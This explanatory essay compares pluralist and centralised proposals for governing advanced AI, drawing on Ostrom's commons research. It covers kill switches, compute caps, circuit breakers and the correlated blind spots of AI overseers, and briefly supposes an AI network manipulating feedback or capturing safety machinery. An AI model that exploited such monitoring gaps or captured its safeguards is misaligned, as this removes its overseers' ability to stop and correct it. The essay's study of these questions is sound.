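# Can many independent institutions govern advanced AI? The arguments and the evidence from the commons

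## What pluralist governance of AI means, and what a commons is

Pluralist governance of AI is the view that authority over advanced AI should lie with many overlapping institutions (firms, auditors, states, local communities, international organisations) rather than with a single developer, government or world agency. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a small number of developers make. Supporters often borrow from the study of shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) documented many cases in which the users of such a resource maintained it for a long time without a private owner or orders from a central ruler. Pluralists ask whether similar arrangements could work for advanced AI.

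Two opposing fears drive the dispute. A single centre of power can make a mistake that nobody else can correct, and whoever runs it can use it for their own ends. Many centres are harder to capture, but each can restrain only those within its reach, and one reckless developer that escapes them all might do enough harm to outweigh the good conduct of the rest. People disagree partly about which fear deserves more weight, and partly because they apply the word "many" to different things.

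### What there can be many of

At least four things can be plural, and they don't have to go together. There can be one developer of frontier AI or several. The systems can have the same values built into them or different ones. One developer could offer models that follow different religious or professional norms for different users, while ten developers could all train towards the same norms. There can be one overseer or several, where an overseer is a body outside the developer that can inspect it, punish it or make it stop. The developers and overseers may all be under one state, or several states may each have some of both.

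People most often confuse the number of builders with the number of overseers. Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, but each country's aviation authority can keep a model out of its own airspace, so there are few builders and many overseers. A town with two hundred restaurants and one health inspectorate has many businesses and one overseer. In AI, few builders and many overseers might mean that a single national or international body develops the most advanced systems, and that courts, foreign inspectors and independent auditors could each halt its work. Many builders and one overseer might mean thirty laboratories overseen by one ministry.

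An argument for having many developers therefore does not by itself support having many overseers. If the worry is that nobody could stop a developer that abused its position, more overseers help directly, while more developers help only to the extent that they check one another. If the worry is that a single careless developer could do irreparable harm, each additional developer increases the risk, though each additional overseer with the power to stop developers may reduce it.

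### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. In the 1950s, Paul Samuelson worked with two kinds of goods, private and public. In 1977, Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, both political scientists, set out a version with four kinds.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
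|---|---|---|
| **Costly to exclude people** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |
| **Cheap to exclude people** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good (or club good): a film in a half-empty cinema |

It is hard to exclude people from either the fishery or the forecast, but the problem with the fishery is that people take too many fish, while too few listeners pay for the forecast. The Ostroms treated both the difficulty of exclusion and the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others as matters of degree, and a good can move from one category to another. Toll gates make it easier to exclude drivers from a road, and at rush hour each additional car slows the others down. AI as a whole does not fit in one category, since computing hardware, trained models and safety from accidents differ in both properties.

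The table classifies things regardless of who owns or runs them. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether a king, a village or nobody controls the fishing. Much confusion about the commons comes from mixing up the type of resource with who controls it, starting with the most famous argument on the subject.

### Hardin's herdsmen

The ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) about population growth. To make his case, he adapted a scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin's version begins with "a pasture open to all". A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin set at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else.

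Suppose that ten herdsmen share the pasture, and that an additional cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grazing, shared equally among the ten. The owner gains 0.8 after bearing his 0.2 of the damage, and the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group loses 1. The owner's gain is the same whatever the others do, so all ten add a cow. Each herdsman then gains 1 from his own cow and loses 0.2 for each of the ten cows, which leaves him worse off by 1 than if nobody had added one, yet he would still gain 0.8 by adding another.

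In general, with *n* herdsmen, a private gain *b* and a total damage *d*, adding a cow pays the individual when *b* is greater than *d/n* and hurts the group when *d* is greater than *b*. The trap covers every case in between, where *b* < *d* < *nb*. With ten herdsmen and a gain of 1, that means any damage between 1 and 10. More users widen the range. With a single owner the range closes up, because he bears the full 2 himself and leaves the cow at home. (Taken literally, Hardin's own figures sit at the edge of the trap: total damage of 1 against a gain of nearly 1 leaves the group about where it started. The ruin he described needs the damage to outgrow the gain as the pasture fills.)

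Hardin's remedy for population growth was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". For crowded national parks, another of his examples, he thought the only reasonable options were to sell the parks or to keep them public and ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He did not list an arrangement that the users devise and police themselves.

Elinor Ostrom's correction starts from that omission. Suppose the ten herdsmen meet, agree to keep their herds at the present size, and set a fine of 1 for each extra cow. An extra cow now brings its owner 0.8 minus the fine of 1, a loss of 0.2, so he has no reason to add it. The pasture and the cattle are the same, but the herdsmen now have a rule, someone to check that it is followed, and the power to keep strangers off. Hardin's pasture had none of these, so it was a case of open access, in which anyone may use a resource and no rule limits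 the use. A commons, in Ostrom's sense, is a shared resource together with the community and the rules that govern its use.

Hardin's arithmetic holds for a pasture without rules. The correction applies to his inference from it that only private owners or the state can prevent ruin. Elinor Ostrom, in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, noted that calls for uniform central regulation agreed with important bodies of theory but lacked the support of extensive research. Field researchers had found that local users worked out their own arrangements, sometimes with outside help, where central authorities had not prevented them from doing so.

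Self-government can still fail. All ten herdsmen benefit when someone watches the herds and collects the fines, but only those who do the work bear the burden. Each therefore has a reason to leave it to the others, and the original problem recurs in enforcing the rules. Only some communities overcome this, and Ostrom condensed what the lasting ones had in common into eight design principles.

### Polycentric governance

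Her work on the commons grew out of an earlier debate about how to govern cities. In the mid-twentieth century, reformers of American local government thought that a metropolitan area, with its dozens of municipalities, counties and special districts, had "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted to merge the governments into one. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the merged government "Gargantua" and argued that scholars should study the existing arrangement before calling it pathological. They described that arrangement as polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

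Formally independent bodies might ignore one another or form a system, and the paper treats this as a question to settle by looking at each case. Bodies form a system to the extent that they take account of one another when they compete, enter into contracts and joint undertakings, and have some way to resolve their conflicts.

They expected such a system to work mainly because public services affect areas of different sizes. Their text, which Vincent Ostrom (1991) reprinted thirty years later in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, notes that a playground matters to a neighbourhood and national defence to a whole country, so no single boundary suits both. An electorate of three million is a clumsy body for planning a local playground. Pasadena was too small for its problem. It suffered severe smog but could do little about it, because polluted air moved across city limits in southern California.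 Counties set up air pollution control districts, but those also proved too small, and the state of California took on a growing part of the work. A polycentric system can thus move a task to a larger body when the effects are wide, so the idea does not imply a preference for small bodies.

Vincent Ostrom's conference paper *Polycentricity* (1972) traces the term "polycentric" to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy. According to *Polycentricity* by Aligica and Tarko (2012), Polanyi argued that science succeeds because researchers choose their own problems and methods while sharing the ideal of truth. No authority could direct them to the truth, he held, because nobody knows beforehand where the answer lies. He contrasted a directed order, in which a superior commands subordinates, with a polycentric order, in which independent parties adjust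 to each other under general rules.

Vincent Ostrom conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the rules that centres of authority share, and he added them to the definition. In this fuller sense, polycentric governance has several centres that are formally independent, overlap, take account of one another, and act within shared rules. He did not claim that every such system performs well, and he named three conditions for efficiency: the units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must cooperate where joint action is worthwhile, and they need a further arrangement for settling disputes.

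Vincent Ostrom disagreed with Polanyi about who should enforce the common rules on the centres themselves. By Ostrom's account, Polanyi assumed that some small group would have to hold the ultimate authority of government. Ostrom thought the American constitution showed another way, since it lets several bodies block each other and lets private persons take officials to court, so that nobody has a final monopoly of force. The disagreement matters for AI because states have no constitution above them, so a polycentric order among states depends on their agreeing both on the rules and on how to enforce them.

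Polycentric systems differ from decentralised ones because their centres have authority that does not depend on a central body's continued permission. A ministry that decentralises by opening regional offices can also close them. Federalism is closer to polycentricity. Vincent Ostrom cited William Riker's standard definition, in which two levels of government rule the same land and people, each is autonomous in at least one area, and there is some guarantee of that autonomy. Ostrom regarded the American federation as a leading case of polycentric order. But a polycentric order need not have exactly two levels, and its centres need not be territorial. A court, a professional association and a national regulator can all have authority over the same firm.

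Vincent Ostrom objected when many of his first readers took polycentricity for a market model. Firms that try to sell a public good to individual buyers fail, because people can enjoy it without paying. Some group must first organise to provide the good and raise the money, and only then can public agencies or private firms compete to supply it. He added that rivalry between public bodies can do harm, and that their cooperation can turn into collusion to take public money. A dozen AI companies competing for customers do not form a system of governance just because there are a dozen of them.

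Having many authorities does not by itself make a system polycentric. Aligica and Tarko also require working rules, so they count peaceful anarchy, in which people keep to common rules without a single enforcer, as polycentric, but not violent anarchy. The authorities must also be independent in practice. Vincent Ostrom described how party bosses in some American cities and states of the late nineteenth century brought formally separate offices under their control, and he thought that a boss who captured every office would have turned a polycentric system into one with a single centre. By the same reasoning, ten AI regulators that all took instructions from one minister would amount to one overseer, and ten that all relied on a developer's own test results would not be much better.

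### Why Elinor Ostrom valued variety

Elinor Ostrom also valued having many different institutions, apart from how well any one of them performed. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues suggested that institutional diversity may matter as much as biological diversity for long-term survival. In this comparison, diversity serves as insurance. A farmer who plants only one strain of wheat could lose the whole crop to blight next year, even if that strain was the best choice for this year's weather.

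She argued that resources and communities differ so much that a uniform rule will suit few of them. She also argued that nobody can tell in advance which rules will work, so communities that try different ones produce knowledge that a single national rule could not. Polanyi had said something similar about science. In a 1998 passage that Aligica and Tarko quote, she granted that opportunists can take over any institution, but argued that citizens have more chances to correct abuses when there are several centres of power at different scales.

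Variety requires people to spend time on meetings, monitoring and disputes that a central office would otherwise handle. It also depends on failures staying small and separate, as they do in most fisheries but may not in AI. If one village ruins its fishing ground, the next village still has its own and can learn from the mistake. Variety among overseers works in a fairly similar way, because two regulators can try different inspection rules and compare results, though a lax regulator's mistake stays local only if the system it let through does. Variety among builders works this way only if everyone else survives one builder's failure.

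## Proposals for governing AI through many bodies

A plan to spread authority over AI has to deal with a builder that is about to do something dangerous and will not listen. The proposals can be compared by asking who sets the rules, who monitors the builders, who can stop a dangerous training run or the release of a dangerous system, and what happens if one party refuses to go along. Most pluralist proposals cover rules and monitoring at length but contain much less about how to stop anyone. Single-project plans start by giving one project the power to stop all others, which leaves the problem of who could stop that project.

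### Communities that make their own rules

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote *Societal and technological progress* (2025) in their own names. They assume that people will keep disagreeing about morality however long they talk. They ask whether an AI system behaves appropriately for its setting, rather than whether it has the right values. For example, a mildly offensive joke may be appropriate from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides a company's technical support.

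The "appropriateness framework" has four principles. Contextual grounding means giving a system information about its setting, such as the region, the time of day or people's social roles. Community customisation lets the people who use a system shape its norms, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation means that the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Polycentric governance divides decisions about appropriate behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

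Suppose a school uses a tutoring app. A pupil might ask it for blunter criticism, the app's developer might rule out some subjects, the platform that distributes the app might ban harassment, and a regulator might forbid the app from storing pupils' data. Each can act within its own layer without the others' permission.

Leibo and colleagues allow for many specialised models to branch off from a single general model, whose provider keeps the fundamental safety guardrails. Their framework calls for many sets of values and many overseers, but one builder could supply the model beneath them all and would keep the guardrails that matter most for a catastrophe. Users and app developers encounter the model only after it is trained, so the regulator is the only party left that might halt a training run. Leibo and colleagues do not describe such a power.

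They know that refusal is a problem. They discuss the temptation to enjoy the benefits of safety while leaving the costs to others, and suggest that overcoming it may require ways to sanction those who don't contribute, but they don't design any. They also ask what happens when an AI system becomes powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback. They reply that the feedback should be decentralised and should grow stronger under attack, but don't provide a mechanism for achieving this. The framework is much more complete as a way to handle disputes over how AI systems should behave than as a way to restrain a reckless developer.

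Communities could also share control over what goes into AI systems. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies such arrangements, many of which already exist. He divides the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including the tests used to evaluate models) and energy. He counts datasets as a commons, even though copying one takes nothing from anyone else, because the labor available to clean, document and host them can run out.

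He then takes Ostrom's eight design principles as functions that an institution can perform for each layer:

- drawing boundaries around the resource and its users
- fitting the rules on use and contribution to local conditions
- letting the people affected change the rules
- monitoring
- imposing sanctions that grow with the offence
- settling disputes
- securing official recognition of the right to organise
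- nesting small bodies inside larger ones

Five layers and eight functions make a grid of forty cells, and each institution fills some of them. In a data trust, people give control of their data to a trustee who must by law use it in their interest. Members of a data cooperative, like those of a credit union, own it, vote on its rules and share what it earns. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records can form a consortium in which each trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. Public computing programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, give researchers access to machines they could not afford. Garrido-Merchán thinks these programmes fall short of self-government by the users, because administrators decide who gets time on the machines.

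Members, or officials who answer to them, set the rules and do the monitoring. Garrido-Merchán's qualitative grading puts sanctions among the weakest parts of his grid, since these bodies can do little to an offender short of expulsion. A hospital consortium can expel a member that sends in corrupted updates. This hurts a hospital that depends on the shared model, but it is no threat to a frontier developer that has its own data and chips and never needed to join. Expulsion would be most effective in the computing layer, because chips are easy to detect and to withhold, and few firms make them. Garrido-Merchán points out that these same features let a few owners easily keep everyone else out, and that well-run commons in the other layers may still depend on those owners. For example, a community that pools its data and releases its model openly may still have to rent machines from one of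 the companies it wanted to be independent of.

### Markets with supervisors

Governments could keep the choice of goals for themselves and leave the technique to others. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to turn laws into workable tests of AI systems, while the industry bodies that have the knowledge do not answer to the public. They had to pay about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from one such body, the International Organization for Standardization, on terms that barred them from sharing the texts. (Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a system would regulate.)

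In their scheme, a government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private organisations then apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve it. The government licenses several, and every company in the field must buy the services of one. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects its clients and penalises violations, while the government audits the regulator. A private regulator for banks might build software that automatically samples transactions and tests how well the banks' AI systems perform.

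A company that pays its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield held that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve the public goals. They would presumably compete on cost and convenience, while licences and audits kept the goals fixed.

The rarer a harm is, the harder it is for an audit to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. A few hundred questions are enough to test that. But suppose the government allows one dangerous answer in a thousand, and a model gives one in two hundred, five times the limit. The model would still have about a 61% chance of giving no dangerous answers on a test of a hundred questions. An auditor has to know enough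 to reject such a test as too small, so the government still needs the expertise it hoped to buy. A catastrophe that would happen only once has no rate to measure beforehand, so the government would have to measure something else, such as how a model behaves in simulated emergencies.

A company that refused to hire a regulator would be breaking the law and face the state's usual penalties. Nobody could halt a training run unless the government took that power or gave it to the private regulators. A licence is also valid only in the territory of the government that issued it. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in many countries, and governments to recognise tests carried out in one another's territory. This would make it easier for a country to join, but it puts no pressure on one that prefers to stay out.

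In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider regulatory markets for a setting where the traders are AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge from many limited agents working together, whereas much safety research assumes it will arrive as one system from one developer. To write a financial report that none could produce alone, one agent could search for news and company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse the trend, while a coordinating agent divided up the work and combined the results. With enough kinds of task covered, such a network might do whatever people can do, without any developer having decided to build it. There might be no single laboratory to inspect and no clear moment when AGI arrived.

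The proposal has four layers of defence, which would work together to contain, for example, a runaway agent. Before the agent may trade, it must pass safety checks, have an identity traceable to its legal owner, and put down a deposit if it wants high-stakes work. If it then floods the market with transactions, an automatic circuit breaker raises its costs or limits its speed, and in a serious case pauses all but essential activity. Human overseers from several independent bodies investigate and can intervene. If they or an automated overseer find malice, the market can revoke the agent's credentials and take its deposit, and the owner can be held legally liable.

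The paper notes that such layers protect well only if they fail for mostly unrelated reasons. If each of the four missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were independent, one event in ten thousand would get past them all. If they shared a blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. Automated overseers built on the same base model as the agents they watch might well share a blind spot.

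This is the fullest account of how to stop an AI system in any of the pluralist proposals, but it applies to agents working inside the market. It does little about a developer's training run, and losing credentials matters only to someone who needs the market. For agents that operate elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements, with verification, so that no country becomes a safe haven. They don't say who would enforce these agreements against a state. They also concede that the scheme needs some central machinery, and that a powerful group of people or the AI network itself could capture it and switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

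### Living with a refuser

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed limiting the damage that a developer who refuses to follow the rules can do. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) called this approach "d/acc", where *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. He argued that societies should speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, and prefer those that don't put someone in charge of everyone else. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to break into. If an engineered virus spreads poorly and hackers can break into few systems, one developer ignoring the rules does less harm.

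The approach needs few rules and no inspectorate, but it assumes that defence can keep up. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin added two measures for governing AI directly. He would first make users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If something stronger proved necessary, he favoured a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies all sign their approval every week. Any one of them could stop the machines by withholding its signature. Because the same signatures would serve every machine, the bodies could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running.

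This all-or-nothing design protects the weak from a selective shutdown, but it also means that the bodies can't stop a lone offender without stopping everyone. A state that made its own chips without the lock would keep running them while chips in the rest of the world were shut down.

Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also want many people to share the work of defence. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It concludes that openness can improve safety, since outsiders can examine a model and fix problems without waiting for its developer, and people from different cultures can take part in oversight. It also finds that defences against attacks on AI agents are limited. Openness allows more people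 to monitor a model, but once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor a regulator can withdraw them all.

### One builder, with or without many overseers

A national project would put the most advanced AI development under one government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The recommendation covered funding, contracts and priority for supplies, but not outside inspection. The government running such a project would set the rules, monitor the work and decide when to stop. Courts and the legislature might restrain it if they could see enough of the work despite its secrecy. The government could ban rival projects at home, but against foreign ones it would have only the usual means of pressure between states.

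An international project could ban rivals over a much wider area. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure facility that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Cloud companies would block larger runs, and the states would verify one another's enforcement. Members would also track AI chips, since anyone who owned enough of them could avoid the cloud. States that didn't join, or that joined and broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.

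A limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train the same model halved every year, then after three years a run at one eighth of the limit would produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose lowering the limit over time, which would bring more and more developers under the ban.

Researchers at the facility would start with systems about as capable as the largest models of 2023, and would build more capable ones only after proving those safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who could overrule the facility if its staff and members accepted inadequate proof. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs the same consortium with a global cap on computation, leaves world leaders and AI experts to decide when further development is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research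 groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a somewhat less secure alternative. They explicitly set aside whether states would agree to any of this and what legal rules would enforce the ban.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more specific about who would hold power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains his plan and a draft treaty, which he models on Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications. He presents it as unfinished and has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to use more than 10<sup>27</sup>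 operations in a training run without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times that of the MAGIC proposal.

Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. The plan sets aside 10% for all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision, and the United States could block one alone.

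Companies could buy shares, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take even the major decisions by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

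The physical safeguards would spread power further than the votes do. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders. One method MacAskill mentions, Shamir's secret sharing, splits a key so that, for example, any six of nine holders can reconstruct it while five learn nothing. With these safeguards, one project would build the model and nine governments would be able to stop it. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept this much constraint, and offers a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty has no clause on kill switches.

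A country outside the project could keep its good standing by verifiably staying below the limit and not attacking members. It would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the members. Declaring that a country has lost its good standing counts as a major decision, so the United States could shield a partner from such a declaration.

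### How the answers compare

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who monitors | Who can stop a dangerous run or release | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness framework | Users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each in their own layer | The same parties, largely through feedback | No named body; the base model's provider keeps the guardrails | No specific remedy |
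| Commons-governed AI | The members of each commons | Members, or officials who answer to them | Each commons, but only for its own resources | Expulsion |
| Distributional AGI safety | Market designers and regulators | Automated systems and several independent overseers | Overseers and circuit breakers, for agents in the market | Agents lose credentials and deposits, and owners face liability; no penalty for states |
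| Regulatory markets | Governments set outcomes; private regulators set methods | Private regulators, under government audit | The licensing government, if it takes or delegates the power | Companies face legal penalties; no hold on states that stay out |
| Defensive, decentralised acceleration | Mainly liability law | No dedicated body | Any of three international bodies, for all large hardware at once | Liability, and better defences for everyone else |
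| National project | One government | The same government | The same government | Legal penalties at home, pressure abroad |
| MAGIC | Member states, by treaty | Cloud companies and member states | Member states for outsiders; unclear for the facility itself | Export controls on chips and chip-making |
| MacAskill's international project | Members, with 52% of the votes for the United States | The project, for large runs in member countries | Leaders of the founding countries, through kill switches | Loss of benefits and of AI-related trade |

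Leibo and colleagues do not say who could stop someone who refuses to comply, and the arrangements Garrido-Merchán describes can do little more than expel them. Regulatory markets and the rules for AI agents could restrain a company, but only if its government wanted them to. Buterin's pause could restrain a state, but only by halting everyone whose hardware has the lock. Of these proposals, only the two international projects would penalize a state that refuses, in both cases by cutting off trade. That would slow a country that still needs to buy chips, but neither plan includes a way to stop one that already has enough.

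## Theoretical arguments for spreading authority

Few pluralist plans could stop anyone determined not to cooperate, so their supporters have to show that spreading authority has other substantial benefits. They argue that people will continue to disagree about values, that no single body knows enough, that several overseers catch more mistakes than one, and that concentrated power is dangerous in itself. These arguments don't all support the same arrangement. Disagreement about values is mainly a reason to let AI systems follow varied norms, while the argument about mistakes is a reason to have many overseers. Only the arguments about knowledge and power bear directly on how many institutions should build advanced AI.

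### Lasting disagreement

Leibo and colleagues reject an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. If that is right, disputes about values come from mistakes, and AI developers should look for the correct answer and build it in. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a proposal in 2004, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". He proposed that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together.

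Without the axiom, the argument for pluralism goes as follows. Some disagreements about how to live never end, but societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people who disagree live side by side. An AI system that embodied one group's values would impose them on everyone else, who would resist. Different communities should therefore decide how the systems they use ought to behave, and the appropriateness framework is meant to let them do so.

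The evidence for the first premise is that people often still disagree after education, information and time to think. This doesn't show whether perfectly informed and unbiased reasoners would disagree. But governance has to work for actual people, so the argument needs only the weaker claim that they won't agree any time soon.

There is a larger gap between lasting disagreement and the need for many authorities, since one developer can serve many norms just as one state can tolerate many religions. A pluralist must also argue that a single authority would not stay tolerant. Leibo and colleagues provide part of that argument when they warn that any attempt to implement one true set of values risks becoming coercive, because it treats people who disagree as mistaken.

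Critics can accept these arguments and still insist on a minimum set of common rules. People with very different values can all want to avoid an engineered pandemic. The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "thick" morality, the detailed code of a particular culture, from "thin" morality, the few general principles that many cultures share. Critics can argue that preventing catastrophe belongs to thin morality, and that a ban on catastrophic systems would fail if each community could opt out.

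Leibo and colleagues reply that thin principles stop being thin once somebody makes them specific. Suppose two governments agree that no AI system may help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. One wants to ban every model that can answer advanced questions about viruses. The other has a large drug industry and would rather check who is asking. They disagree about how much risk to accept and who should bear the cost. Each may also wait to act until it is sure the other will. Even appealing to survival does not settle such disputes, because some cultures rank sacred values above it.

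This reply shows that a common minimum is hard to reach, but not that the world can do without one. If anything, the temptation to leave the burden of safety to others is a reason for a common rule with penalties. Leibo and colleagues' account of social order suggests how such a rule could work without shared values. People obey a court ruling they dislike because they accept the procedure, fear punishment, benefit from the system as a whole or are simply used to it. Governments could adopt the same ban for similarly mixed reasons, and several overseers could enforce it. So disagreement is a reason to let rules vary above a minimum, but the minimum still has to be the same for everyone.

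### Dispersed knowledge and parallel trials

Ostrom thought nobody can tell in advance which rules will suit a fishery, and Polanyi thought much the same about the direction of science. Nobody yet knows which inspections, liability rules or training methods will keep advanced AI safe either. Many bodies should learn faster than one if people close to a problem know things that never reach a central office, and if the bodies can try different solutions and copy whatever works.

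Leibo and colleagues add two reasons to distrust central design. First, people follow many inherited rules without understanding what they do, and punish breaches of pointless rules as well as important ones. A designer who removed the rules that looked pointless might remove one that cooperation depends on. Second, plans that rest on long chains of abstract reasoning are fragile. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only 35%.

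Parallel trials can make up for some of this ignorance. Suppose each approach has a 20% chance of working. A body that tries one approach will probably fail, but if five bodies try five different ones, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. The approaches must really differ, though, and the bodies must be able to tell afterwards which one succeeded.

But the same arithmetic applies to disasters. Suppose each trial also has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm. After ten rounds, the risk of such harm is about 10% with a single body and 39% with five working in parallel. Learning by trial therefore suits playgrounds and fishing rules better than the most dangerous AI training runs.

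Pluralists have two answers. The first is to experiment where failure is safe. Regulators can compare different inspections, reporting duties and fines without anyone training another frontier model, and developers can test new methods on small models first. The second is that a single project would also make irreversible bets, with fewer outsiders to point out its errors. In the example, if the lack of criticism raised the single project's risk from 1% to 6% per round, it would be more dangerous than the five bodies together. Nobody has measured either number. The case for many frontier builders depends on these numbers, unlike the case for varied rules and small experiments.

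### Redundancy

Several overseers may catch a hazardous system that one would miss. Suppose five overseers examine every new system and each misses 20% of the hazardous ones. If their misses are independent, all five will miss about one hazardous system in 3,000 (0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%).

Now suppose that 5% of hazards are of a kind that none of the five can detect, perhaps because they all rely on the same test. About 5% of hazards then get past everyone, nearly 160 times as many as before. Five overseers are still much better than one, who would miss 20%, but adding more with the same blind spot cannot bring the share below 5%.

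Overseers can also be wrong in the other direction. If each objects to 5% of safe systems, and any one of them can veto a release, a safe system gets through only when all five approve. That happens 77% of the time, so the overseers block about 23% of safe systems. They could reduce this by requiring more than one objection, at the price of letting more hazards through. With independent errors, the figures are:

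| Objections needed to block a system | Hazardous systems that get through | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032% | 23% |
| Two | 0.67% | 2.3% |
| Three | 5.8% | 0.12% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that one system in a hundred is hazardous. Compared with a single overseer, five overseers with a veto each would stop about 20 more hazardous systems in every 10,000 systems reviewed, but would wrongly block about 1,740 more safe ones. That is 87 safe systems blocked for each additional hazardous one stopped, or about 116 if the five share the 5% blind spot. Blocking that many safe systems is clearly worthwhile to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent an offensive joke.

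Data on model errors can help estimate how large a blind spot overseers are likely to share, at least when they use AI models to examine other AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to the same multiple-choice questions. In one public set of results covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In another covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

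These percentages can't be applied directly to the example because they leave out how often two models are both wrong. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He gave nine models from seven companies a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. By coincidence, 5.1% is almost exactly the size of the blind spot assumed above.

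Kohli summed up the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The errors of his nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so adding more equally similar models would never raise it above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for automated judges in general.

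Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from Anthropic and Google. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the panel fell to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. He estimated that a panel of people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, though his calculation treated the people as interchangeable.

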